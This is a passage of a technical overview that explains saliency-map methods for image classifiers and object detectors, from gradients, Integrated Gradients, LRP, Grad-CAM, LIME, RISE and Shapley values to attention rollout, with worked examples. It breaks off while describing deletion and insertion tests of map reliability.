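# Saliency methods for image classifiers and object detectors: what they cover, how reliable they are, and how to choose

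## What does a saliency map explain in a classifier, and what in a detector?

A saliency map is a heatmap over an image that scores how much each part of the image mattered to one output of a model. Engineers use them to check what a model depends on. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain et al., 2020) describes a case in which other researchers grouped a model's maps by similarity and found that the model relied on a watermark in photographs from PASCAL VOC, a widely used dataset.

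Most saliency methods are post-hoc, which the overview *xAI-CV* (2025) defines as running on a trained model without changing its design. They either use signals inside the network, such as gradients (how fast an output changes as a pixel changes), or alter the input and measure how the output changes.

Researchers built most of these methods for classifiers, which give one set of class scores for a whole image. A detector finds the objects in an image and gives each one a box, a class and a confidence. *Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025) describes research on explaining detectors as scarce compared with work on classifiers, even though its keyword searches found 1,070 articles for 2022 and 3,680 for 2024. *EIVE* (Xiang, Li and Dai, 2026) still describes classification as the relatively mature field and detection as the hard case, because a detector's output has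 to cover both what an object is and where it is, often for several overlapping objects at once.

Salient object detection has a similar name, but it predicts which objects attract a human observer's attention rather than explaining a model's output. *Salient Object Detection in the Deep Learning Era* (2019) surveys the field.

### The classifier: one score per class

A street photo, 1,000 pixels wide and 600 high, shows two partly overlapping people and a bicycle. A classifier turns the whole photo into a list of numbers, one per class. Classifiers for the ImageNet challenge, the standard test of the early 2010s, produced 1,000 numbers.

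Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, stated the problem in the form that most later work follows. Given an image $I_0$, a class $c$ and the function $S_c(I)$ that computes the score of that class, rank the pixels of $I_0$ by their influence on $S_c(I_0)$. They began with a model simple enough to make the answer obvious:

$$S_c(I) = w_c^{T} I + b_c$$

Here $I$ is the image as a single list of pixel values, $w_c$ holds one weight per pixel, and $b_c$ is a constant. The size of a pixel's weight measures its importance, and arranging the weights as a picture gives the saliency map. Deep networks are not linear, so a pixel's influence depends on the other pixels. Saliency methods differ in how they handle this dependence.

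The number that a map explains is its target score. For a classifier the obvious target is the score of the predicted class, though even here there is a choice to make. Classifiers usually convert raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Suppose a classifier gives the street photo raw scores of 4 for "person", 3 for "bicycle" and 0 for "dog", its only classes. The probability of "person" is then 0.72. If covering the bicycle lowers the bicycle score to 0 and leaves the person score at 4, the probability of "person" rises to 0.96. A map of the probability would therefore mark the bicycle as evidence against "person", while a map of the raw score would leave the bicycle blank. Simonyan and colleagues preferred the raw score when they generated images typical of a class, because an optimiser can raise a probability just by lowering the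 scores of the other classes.

Once an engineer has made that choice, the map can explain only the classifier's "person" score. The classifier has no separate output for the person on the left, so a map that highlights both people may be entirely correct.

### The detector: from pixels to boxes

Ren, He and colleagues (2015), in *Faster R-CNN*, described a detector whose steps are easy to follow, and many explanation studies still use it.

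Convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, first reduce the street photo to a grid of roughly 60 by 40 positions. Each position holds a list of numbers, the image features, that summarises a patch of the photo. The network then places nine reference boxes, called anchors, at each position, one for each combination of three sizes and three shapes. That makes about 20,000 candidate boxes.

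For each anchor the network computes an objectness score, which in Faster R-CNN measures whether the box holds an object of any known class as opposed to background. It also computes four numbers that shift and resize the anchor. If the anchor has its centre at $x_a$ and a width of $w_a$, and the network outputs $t_x$ and $t_w$, then the centre $x$, the width $w$ and the left edge $x_{\min}$ of the new box are

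$$x = x_a + t_x w_a, \qquad w = w_a e^{t_w}, \qquad x_{\min} = x - \tfrac{w}{2}$$

No single output of the network is the left edge, which comes from two outputs and the anchor together.

The network then discards near-duplicate candidates and passes the best ones, often 300 at test time, to further layers. These layers use the features inside each region to score every class and adjust the box again.

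To tell whether two boxes are near-copies, or whether a predicted box matches a labelled one, the field uses box overlap, also known as intersection over union or IoU. For boxes $A$ and $B$,

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{\text{area of } A \cap B}{\text{area of } A \cup B}$$

IoU runs from 0 for boxes that do not touch to 1 for identical boxes. If each person in the street photo fills a box 100 pixels wide and 300 high, and the right-hand box starts 50 pixels further right, the boxes share 15,000 square pixels and together cover 45,000, so their IoU is one third. *Alpha-IoU* (2021) describes a common rule that a detection counts as correct only if its box has an IoU above 0.5 with the labelled box. Under that rule, a box halfway off the left-hand person would count as an error even with the right class.

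Several candidate boxes usually end up on the same object. The standard remedy is non-maximum suppression. *Soft-NMS* (Bodla, Singh and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a loop that keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every remaining box whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats with the boxes that are left. In the final round of suppression, the loop runs separately for each class, so a "person" box cannot delete a "bicycle" box.

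Non-maximum suppression (NMS) can also delete the box around another person. Bodla and colleagues give the example of two overlapping horses that a detector found with scores of 0.95 and 0.8. Suppose the two people in the street photo had those scores, with the right-hand person at 0.8. Their boxes have an IoU of one third, so a threshold of 0.3, the default in the detectors Bodla and colleagues tested, would remove the right-hand person from the output even though the network had found them. A threshold of 0.5 would keep both people. Soft-NMS keeps an overlapping box but lowers its score. In its linear version, the right-hand person's score becomes 0.8 × (1 − 1/3), or about 0.53. An explanation of that score needs to take into account that it depends partly on the person next to them.

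### Three types of detector

Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector that proposes regions and then classifies them. One-stage detectors skip the proposals and predict boxes and classes directly. The original YOLO (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015, *You Only Look Once*) divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid and predicts two boxes per cell, 98 in all, in a single pass.

*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, the first transformer detector. Such detectors use a fixed set of learned queries, which are lists of numbers used to gather information from across the image. Each query yields either one object or "no object". Training pairs every real object with exactly one query, so DETR needs neither anchors nor non-maximum suppression.

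The types of detector are no longer clearly distinct. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most detectors built on convolutional networks still remove duplicate detections after prediction. YOLO26, a one-stage model, skips this step by default and returns at most 300 detections. It also has a denser output layer with 8,400 candidates, which needs duplicate removal but is usually slightly more accurate. Anyone explaining a YOLO26 detection has to know which output layer produced it.

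### A detector has no obvious target score

Petsiuk and colleagues point out that existing saliency methods can explain only a single number. A classifier supplies one, but a detector supplies several for each candidate: the corners of a box, a probability for every class and, in many designs, an objectness score. On COCO, the standard detection dataset with 80 classes, the dense layer of YOLO26 gives 84 numbers for each of its 8,400 candidates, or 705,600 per image. Before applying any saliency method, the user has to choose one of these numbers or combine several, and the right choice depends on the question they want to answer.

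| Question about the street photo | Number that a map could explain |
|---|---|
| Why "person"? (classifier) | The "person" score of the whole image |
| Why this person and not the other? | The "person" score of one particular candidate box |
| Why "person" and not another class? | The class scores of that box, compared |
| Why is the left edge here? | The horizontal position of that edge |
| Why did the detector miss the bicycle? | No number in the final output |

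Explaining the detection of one person in a photo of two requires an instance-specific map, which explains one detected object instead of every object of its class. Picking the right candidate in the original photo is easy. It is harder when a method alters the photo and runs the detector again, because the candidates can change considerably. The box for the left-hand person may have moved or disappeared, so the method needs a rule for deciding which new box, if any, is the same detection.

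A detector's confidence in a class can also combine several quantities. Redmon and colleagues trained YOLO's box confidence to equal the probability that an object is present multiplied by the IoU between the predicted box and the true one, and at test time they multiplied this confidence by the class probability. A final score of 0.6 for "person" might come from a clear detection of a person with a loose box or an uncertain detection with a tight one. A saliency map of that score shows which pixels mattered to the product, but it cannot separate those that mattered to the class from those that mattered to the fit of the box.

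*DExT* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2022), a toolkit for explaining detectors, makes five maps for every detection, one for the raw class score and one for each of the four box edges. The network outputs box offsets rather than edge positions, so DExT converts the offsets into image coordinates before computing the gradient for an edge. Petsiuk and colleagues instead combine box, class and objectness into one similarity score, which gives a single map per detection. Five maps give more information than one, but the reader has to examine all of them.

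The missed bicycle is the hardest case. A detector scores many candidates that never reach its final output, so Petsiuk and colleagues go a little too far when they argue that gradient methods cannot handle this case at all because there is no detection to trace back from. When Padmanabhan and colleagues wanted maps from a half-trained detector that returned no detections, they used the output box that the fully trained version later reported for the same object.

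The workaround needs a discarded candidate related to the bicycle, and there may not be one. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) studied the objects that detectors miss after a change of surroundings. The pattern of misses fitted a failure to form a usable candidate, and most were not detections with slightly too little confidence. In such a case, the user has to specify the detection that should have appeared, with the true box and the class "bicycle", and measure how close the detector comes to it.

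### Why the box is not already an explanation

A detector draws a box around each object to show where it is. A saliency map can show where the evidence for the object lies, which may be elsewhere. Petsiuk and colleagues found detectors relying on the tap above a sink, on the poles beside a pair of skis, and on a cat's face more than its body.

The pixels that determined the left edge of the person in the street photo need not lie near that edge. YOLO predicts each box from features of the entire image, and every DETR query can draw on the whole image as context. Even in Faster R-CNN, a predicted box can be larger than the image patch used to predict it. Ren and colleagues remark that one can roughly infer an object's extent from its middle.

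In 2026, Zlotnikov and colleagues measured how much detectors depend on an object's surroundings. They took COCO photographs with a single labelled object and replaced the background with another natural scene, leaving the object's appearance unchanged. They then ran five detectors, covering all three types, on the edited images. Missed objects rose by 90% for Deformable DETR, a transformer detector, and by 227% for Faster R-CNN, with the other three in between. False alarms fell for all five.

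Pasting an object into a new scene leaves artefacts, which might account for part of the effect. The team therefore also sorted 36,335 objects in unaltered photographs by how strongly each object's class is associated with the kind of scene it appears in, and they report the same behaviour. The size of the effect varies a lot with the new background. In a test over the whole validation set, misses rose by only 13% on average when the background was replaced with a plain colour.

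Using context is not a fault in a detector. People identify half-hidden objects from their surroundings, and the review *Context in object detection* (2025) concludes that the same information generally helps computer vision systems avoid both misses and false alarms. A map that spreads beyond the box may accurately show what a good detector uses.

### Task coverage and reliability

Task coverage is one of two properties that matter when choosing a saliency method for a detector. It is the range of tasks, outputs, model types and errors to which researchers have applied the method. The DExT experiments, for example, cover class scores and box edges on one-stage and two-stage detectors, but no transformer detectors. They also cover three kinds of error, namely wrong classes, badly placed boxes and missed objects.

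Reliability is how far one can trust the resulting map. It has several parts, each of which needs its own kind of test. The central one is faithfulness, or how well the map reflects what the model's output depends on. *PIEDet* (2026), which proposes a detector with built-in explanations, argues that faithfulness is difficult to guarantee in post-hoc methods because they run separately from the detector's own computation. A reliable map should also depend on the trained model, so scrambling the network's weights should change it. It should be stable, so a trivial change to the photo should not alter it much. And it should be useful to people, for instance by helping an engineer work out why the bicycle is missing.

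Plausibility, or how well a map matches what people would point to, is easy to mistake for faithfulness. Suppose the detector found the left-hand person in the street photo largely because of the bicycle beside them. A faithful map would be brightest on the bicycle, and most viewers would think the map was wrong. A map that neatly traced the person's outline would look far better, but it would hide the detector's reliance on the bicycle, which the engineer needed to know about.

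## How do the saliency methods built for classifiers work?

Simonyan and colleagues began with a linear classifier, whose weights formed the saliency map. A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, so a saliency method must calculate a substitute, either from signals inside the network or by altering the image. Either way, the method takes an image $x$ and a target score $S(x)$ and outputs one number for each pixel, patch or region.

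### Gradients

Close to one particular image $x_0$, a network behaves almost like a linear model:

$$S(x) \approx w^{T}x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

The gradient $w$ takes the place of the linear weights. Backpropagation computes all the derivatives in $w$ in one pass from the output back through the layers. A colour pixel has three values and therefore three derivatives, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the one with the largest magnitude. A pixel is bright in the map if a tiny change to it would change the score a lot.

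These maps contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues turned them into bounding boxes and entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge with a network trained only on image labels. Their error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on more than image labels.

The maps are also speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, added noise to a photograph, too faint for a person to see, and found that the derivatives for a single pixel swung sharply while the predicted class stayed the same. Their remedy is to average the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the image:

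$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

They judged by eye that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best and that the map hardly changed beyond about 50 copies. They also left open the possibility that the speckle is accurate and the network does depend on scattered pixels, in which case smoothing would hide that dependence.

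SmoothGrad introduces some noise of its own. Adding noise to a pixel already near white can push it outside the valid range, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) estimates that such samples account for up to 12.62% of the noise.

The sign of the gradient matters too. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, the average of signed gradients is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model. This no longer holds when absolute values are averaged. Yet Smilkov and colleagues got clearer pictures on ImageNet with absolute values, probably because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one give gradients of opposite sign.

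Guided Backpropagation gets cleaner pictures by changing the backward pass itself. Most of these networks use ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Let $z$ be a unit's input on the way forward and $R$ the signal that reaches the unit on the way back. The unit then passes on

$$\text{plain gradient: } R\cdot\mathbf{1}[z>0] \qquad\quad \text{guided: } R\cdot\mathbf{1}[z>0]\cdot\mathbf{1}[R>0]$$

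where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, designed the rule to show which patterns excite a neuron. It blocks every negative signal, so evidence against a class drops out, and the result is no longer the gradient of the network. Smilkov and colleagues found its maps the sharpest of those they compared but the worst at telling apart two classes in the same photo. Later tests raised a more basic doubt, about whether the maps depend on the trained weights at all.

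### Integrated Gradients

A gradient can also be zero where the evidence is strongest. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a network of one input and one ReLU:

$$F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would assign the input no importance, even though raising it from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1. An image classifier can behave the same way when a photo contains more than enough evidence for a class.

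Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient along the way instead of taking it only at the end. The user picks a baseline $x'$, a reference input such as a black image, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the photo. The contribution of pixel value $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second:

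$$\mathrm{IG}(2) = (2 - 0)\int_0^1 F'(2\alpha)\,d\alpha = 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$$

The input now gets credit for the entire change. In general, the contributions of all pixels add up to $S(x) - S(x')$, a property called completeness. If the "person" score is 4 for the street photo and 0.5 for a black image, the contributions add up to 3.5. Software approximates the integral with a sum over steps, and the user can check the result against this total. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 steps enough to come within 5%. If the contributions differ from the total by more than that, the user should add steps.

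The weak point is the baseline. The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero wherever the photo matches the baseline, so with a black baseline, a black ball on a white background gets zero attribution however much the classifier depended on the ball. A black image also isn't always neutral. In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) fed one to the detector DETR and still got boxes and class scores.

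Expected Gradients, a later variant, averages the result over several baselines. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, object that this treats good and bad baselines alike. They used six baselines: black, white, the photo's median colour, the average colour of its corners and two images of random noise. A baseline gets more weight if hiding only a few of the top-ranked pixels in its map is enough to lower the score. They report better maps than plain averaging on six convolutional networks and one transformer, though their method takes more computation. Because the weights come from hiding pixels, a test that also hides pixels will tend to favour the method.

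Sundararajan and colleagues argued for Integrated Gradients from axioms, which are properties that any attribution should have. The pixels' contributions add up to the same total along every smooth path from the baseline to the photo, but each pixel's share depends on the path. They chose the straight line because it treats interchangeable inputs equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original claims of uniqueness, and give four new sets of axioms that do single out the method. These results don't determine which baseline to use, and in practice that choice can change the map a great deal.

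### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the score in a single backward pass. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the score as the relevance of the output neuron. They share it out among the neurons of the layer below, and repeat this until it reaches the pixels. The conservation rule requires the total to stay the same at every layer:

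$$S(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)}$$

Many ways of sharing satisfy this rule. The basic one follows the forward pass. If neuron $i$ contributed $z_{ij}$ (its activation times the connecting weight) to neuron $j$, whose total input was $z_j$, then it receives

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

If a neuron has a relevance of 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and −1, the inputs receive relevances of 3 and −1, which add up to 2. Negative relevance marks evidence against the class. When Bach and colleagues explained the score for "6" on a handwritten 2, the lower part of the digit, which resembles a 6, had positive relevance, and the arc at the top had negative relevance.

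The basic rule breaks down when contributions nearly cancel. Had the two inputs contributed 3 and −2.9, they would receive 60 and −58. One fix adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the denominator. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the shares fall to 30 and −29, but these add up to 1, so half the relevance has vanished. Bias terms, the constants that a network adds to a neuron's input, absorb relevance in the same way. Another fix handles positive and negative contributions separately, with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that add up to 1:

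$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{z_j^{+}} + \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^{-}}{z_j^{-}}\right)R_j$$

With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$, the shares are 4 and −2 and the total is again 2.

So the same neuron can pass down 60, 30 or 4 depending on the rule. According to *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025), the main problem with the modified rules is that users have to tune the constants, or mix rules, for each dataset.

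Sundararajan and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that LRP can explain two networks differently even when they give the same output for every input. They constructed such a pair. Training could produce either network, so the map would depend on which one it happened to produce. Sarpong and Commey list LRP's standard rules as giving equivalent networks the same explanation, but only for certain families of network. The counterexample shows that this does not hold for networks in general.

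LRP is also harder to implement than a gradient, because each type of layer needs a suitable rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) addresses this by passing relevance along the graph of operations that software such as PyTorch already records to compute gradients, and presents this as a method for any model.

### Activation maps

Activation maps work at a late convolutional layer, where a channel may respond to something as large as a face or a wheel. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of channel $k$ at grid position $(i,j)$, and let $Z$ be the number of positions. Class Activation Mapping (CAM) applies to networks that average each channel over the grid and feed the averages straight into a linear classifier:

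$$S_c = \sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The map on the right is the score before averaging. *xAI-CV* notes that the method does not work on a network without that averaging layer.

*Grad-CAM* (2016) removed the restriction. In place of the classifier's weights it uses the gradient of the class score for each channel, averaged over the grid:

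$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

On a network with the architecture CAM requires, $\alpha^c_k$ equals $w^c_k / Z$, so the Grad-CAM and CAM maps differ only in scale and the ReLU.

Suppose that in the street photo, one channel responds to faces and has a value of 4 in one grid cell, and another responds to wheels and has a value of 2 in a different cell. If the averaged gradients of the "person" target are 0.5 and −1 respectively, the weighted sum is 2 at the face and −2 at the wheel. The ReLU then sets the value at the wheel to zero, so the finished map shows the face but not that the wheel counted against "person".

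Grad-CAM's maps are coarse. A 7 by 7 grid on a photo 224 pixels wide has 49 values, and software stretches each over a square of 32 by 32 pixels. *Grad-CAM* also combines the map with a finer pixel-level one, which restores the detail.

Averaging the gradient can lose information as well. Say a channel has a gradient of +1 at the left of the grid and −1 at the right, and is active only at the left, with a value of 3. The average gradient is zero and the channel disappears from the map, although it raised the score. LayerCAM, in the form that Cui and Fan give, keeps a separate weight for each position:

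$$M^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big)A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The channel now contributes 3 at the left. Keeping positions separate also makes it possible to use earlier layers, which have finer grids. LayerCAM merges the maps from several depths.

Grad-CAM++ deals with photos that contain several objects of one class. Imagine that one channel covers the left-hand person with 12 active cells and another covers the half-hidden person on the right with 3. If the gradient is the same in every active cell and zero elsewhere, averaging over the grid gives the second channel a quarter of the weight of the first, and the second person fades. Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

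$$\alpha^c_k = \sum_{i,j} a^k_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big), \qquad a^k_{ij} = \frac{g^{(2)}_{kij}}{2g^{(2)}_{kij} + \sum_{p,q}A^k_{pq}\,g^{(3)}_{kij}}$$

Here $g^{(2)}$ and $g^{(3)}$ are the second and third derivatives of the target with respect to $A^k_{ij}$. The more active a channel is across the grid, the less weight each of its cells gets, so large and small objects contribute more equally. In a ReLU network, the higher derivatives of a raw score are zero almost everywhere, so the target has to be a smooth function of the score, such as its exponential. Both people then appear in the map, but it doesn't show which regions belong to which person.

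Cui and Fan criticise this family for multiplying an activation by its local gradient without stating a baseline. The flat stretch in $F(x)$ can occur between a feature and the score as well as between a pixel and the score, and Grad-CAM and LayerCAM also assign the feature no importance there.

### Masking

Masking methods need only the classifier's output. Occlusion, which *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied to image classifiers, slides a patch across the photo and records how far the score falls at each position:

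$$\phi_p = S(x) - S(x \text{ with patch } p \text{ covered})$$

The result is easy to understand, but it can miss evidence that appears twice. Suppose the "bicycle" score of the street photo is 1 if at least one wheel is visible and 0 otherwise. A patch too small to cover both wheels at once leaves the score at 1, so occlusion gives both wheels a saliency of zero.

LIME hides many parts at once. It divides the photo into segments of similar colour, hides random sets of them, runs the classifier on each altered photo and fits a simple linear model $g$ to the scores:

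$$g^{*} = \arg\min_{g}\sum_{z}\pi(z)\,\big(S(x_z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $z$ lists which segments are visible and $x_z$ is the altered photo. The function $\pi$ gives more weight to photos close to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated models. The coefficients of $g$ form the map. If each wheel is one segment, fitting $g$ to all four combinations of visible and hidden wheels, with equal weights and no penalty, gives each wheel a coefficient of 0.5. The user must choose the segments, what counts as close and the colour that hides a segment, and each choice can change the map. Sundararajan and colleagues add that nothing guarantees that the altered photos lie outside the flat part of the score.

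RISE, the forerunner of the detector method by Petsiuk and colleagues, needs neither segments nor a fitted model. It makes $N$ random masks by drawing a small grid of zeros and ones and enlarging it smoothly to the size of the photo. Each mask is then weighted by the score of the photo seen through it:

$$M_i = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[m]}\sum_{n=1}^{N} S(x \odot m_n)\,m_{n,i}$$

where $m_{n,i}$ is the value of mask $n$ at pixel $i$, $\mathbb{E}[m]$ is the average mask value and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. For masks of pure zeros and ones, this estimates the average score over the masks in which pixel $i$ is visible. If each wheel is visible half the time, independently of the other, a wheel pixel gets 1 and a patch of empty road gets 0.75. The background of a RISE map is therefore not zero, and only differences within the map mean anything. Too few masks leave random blotches.

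Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly between players. Let $v(T)$ be the score when only the segments in the set $T$ are visible. Reveal all $n$ segments one by one, note how much the score rises when segment $i$ appears, and average over every possible order $\pi$:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(T_{\pi,i}\cup\{i\}) - v(T_{\pi,i})\big]$$

where $T_{\pi,i}$ is the set of segments revealed before $i$. Whichever wheel appears first raises the score by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5. The values always add up to the difference between the full photo and the fully hidden one, the same property that Integrated Gradients has.

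Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues show that for the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of zero and inputs $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley values split it equally between the two inputs. They call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

Computing exact Shapley values for every pixel takes too much computation. A 100 by 100 image has 10,000 pixels, and even one ordering takes 10,000 runs of the classifier. Practical versions group pixels into segments and estimate the values from samples. Sarpong and Commey describe KernelSHAP, one such version, as LIME with a particular choice of $\pi$ and no penalty, which makes the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values.

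Every masking method shows the classifier photos unlike any it saw in training, such as a street with a grey square in it. The score may therefore fall because of the square itself rather than because of what it covers. One alternative fills the masked area with content that fits the surroundings, but this requires a second model.

### Transformer classifiers

A vision transformer cuts the photo into patches and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. The common ViT-B/16 uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so a photo of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 tokens. The model adds a class token to combine information for the final score. Each layer updates every token with information from the others, weighted by attention weights that add up to 1. The layer computes several sets of these weights in parallel, one for each attention head.

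The class token's attention weights in the last layer can be misleading as a saliency map, because earlier layers have already mixed information between tokens. Suppose that in the first of two layers the token for the bicycle's saddle gives 80% of its attention to the wheel and 20% to itself, and that in the second the class token attends only to the saddle. The last layer's attention would mark the saddle and leave the wheel blank.

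Attention rollout follows the mixing through all $L$ layers. It averages each layer's attention matrix $A$ with the identity matrix $I$, because a transformer also carries each token forward unchanged, and multiplies the results:

$$\tilde{A} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(A^{(L)} + I\big)\cdots\tfrac{1}{2}\big(A^{(1)} + I\big)$$

The map is the class token's row, arranged as a 14 by 14 grid. If the class token attends only to itself in the first layer of the example, the saddle now gets 0.3 and the wheel 0.2.

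This formula doesn't include the class score, so rollout produces the same map for "person" and "bicycle". It also leaves out what the tokens contain and what the other layers do with them. A token can receive heavy attention and still have no effect on the score. Sarpong and Commey cite work showing that quite different attention weights can lead to nearly the same prediction.

Chefer and colleagues brought the class back in with gradients. In the method that Cui and Fan list as GAE, each attention weight is multiplied by the gradient of the class score with respect to it. Negative products become zero, and the rest are averaged over the $H$ heads:

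$$\bar{A}^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^{(\ell,h)}}\odot A^{(\ell,h)}\Big), \qquad R = \big(I + \bar{A}^{(L)}\big)\cdots\big(I + \bar{A}^{(1)}\big)$$

An attention weight now counts only if increasing it would raise the chosen score. As a result, the method has the weakness of local gradients and loses evidence against the class.

Sarpong and Commey name rollout and a version of LRP for transformers as the two standard methods in 2026. Cui and Fan, writing the same year, list a wider range of methods. DIX combines GAE with Integrated Gradients, while TAM treats the flow of information between layers as a Markov chain, a process in which each step depends only on the one before. ViT-CX and TIS return to masking. ViT-CX measures how the tokens' contents affect the output, and TIS runs the model on samples of the tokens. Cui and Fan say that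 DIX and TAM apply Integrated Gradients incorrectly.

Some older methods also run on a vision transformer unchanged. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients need only derivatives, and occlusion and RISE need only outputs. Grad-CAM can work too, with the 196 patch tokens replacing the convolutional grid, provided the user picks a layer whose patch tokens still influence the class token. *xAI-CV* rules out CAM-style methods because a vision transformer has no such grid, but that is too strict for Grad-CAM.

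### Cost and access

The number of runs differs between methods by a factor of thousands. The counts in the table are for one map of one class on a photo 224 pixels wide. For occlusion, a 32-pixel patch moves 16 pixels at a time, which gives 13 positions in each direction.

| Method | What the user needs from the network | Runs for one map | Smallest unit in the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation | Gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward | Pixel |
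| SmoothGrad | Gradients | About 50 of each | Pixel |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | 20 to 300 of each | Pixel |
| LRP | Every layer's weights and activations | 1 forward, 1 backward | Pixel |
| Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ | One layer's activations and gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward | Grid cell |
| Occlusion | Output only | 170 forward | Patch |
| LIME | Output only | Hundreds to thousands forward | Segment |
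| RISE | Output only | Thousands forward | Enlarged mask cell |
| Shapley values, 50 segments | Output only | About 50 forward per sampled order | Segment |
| Attention rollout | Attention weights | 1 forward | Image patch |
| Gradient-weighted attention | Attention weights and their gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward | Image patch |

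## How is the reliability of a saliency map tested?

Nobody knows the true saliency map of a trained network, except in a few specially built cases. Datasets label where an object is but, as *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out, not the evidence a model relied on. Each test therefore measures a substitute for correctness, and a map can do well on it and still be wrong.

### Pointing at the labelled object

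*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the pointing game, which checks whether the brightest pixel of a map falls on the labelled object. The score is the fraction of maps that hit the object, usually averaged over classes.

One pixel reveals little about the rest of the map. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) cites a finding that the game was too forgiving, and uses a version that counts every point above a threshold. *Score-CAM* (2019) went further with the energy-based pointing game, which measures how much of the map's total saliency lies inside the labelled box $B$:

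$$\mathrm{EBPG} = \frac{\sum_{p \in B} M_p}{\sum_{p} M_p}$$

This score depends on how the user scales the map. Suppose a RISE map of the street photo has a value of 1 everywhere in the left-hand person's box and 0.75 everywhere else. The box covers 5% of the photo, so the score is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.7125), or about 7%. If the user first subtracts the lowest value from every pixel, the score becomes 100%. Large objects also raise the score, since a uniform map gets 80% if the box fills 80% of the photo.

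Both versions assume that the model used only the object. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road. A map that correctly marks the road gets a lower score for doing so. Pointing scores therefore measure plausibility, and are evidence of faithfulness only when the tester has separate evidence that the model ignores the surroundings.

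### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed two tests that need no labels. Deletion removes pixels in order of saliency, starting with the highest, and records the class probability after each step. If the map has found the evidence, the probability should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. Suppose the probability is 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the pixels removed. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of

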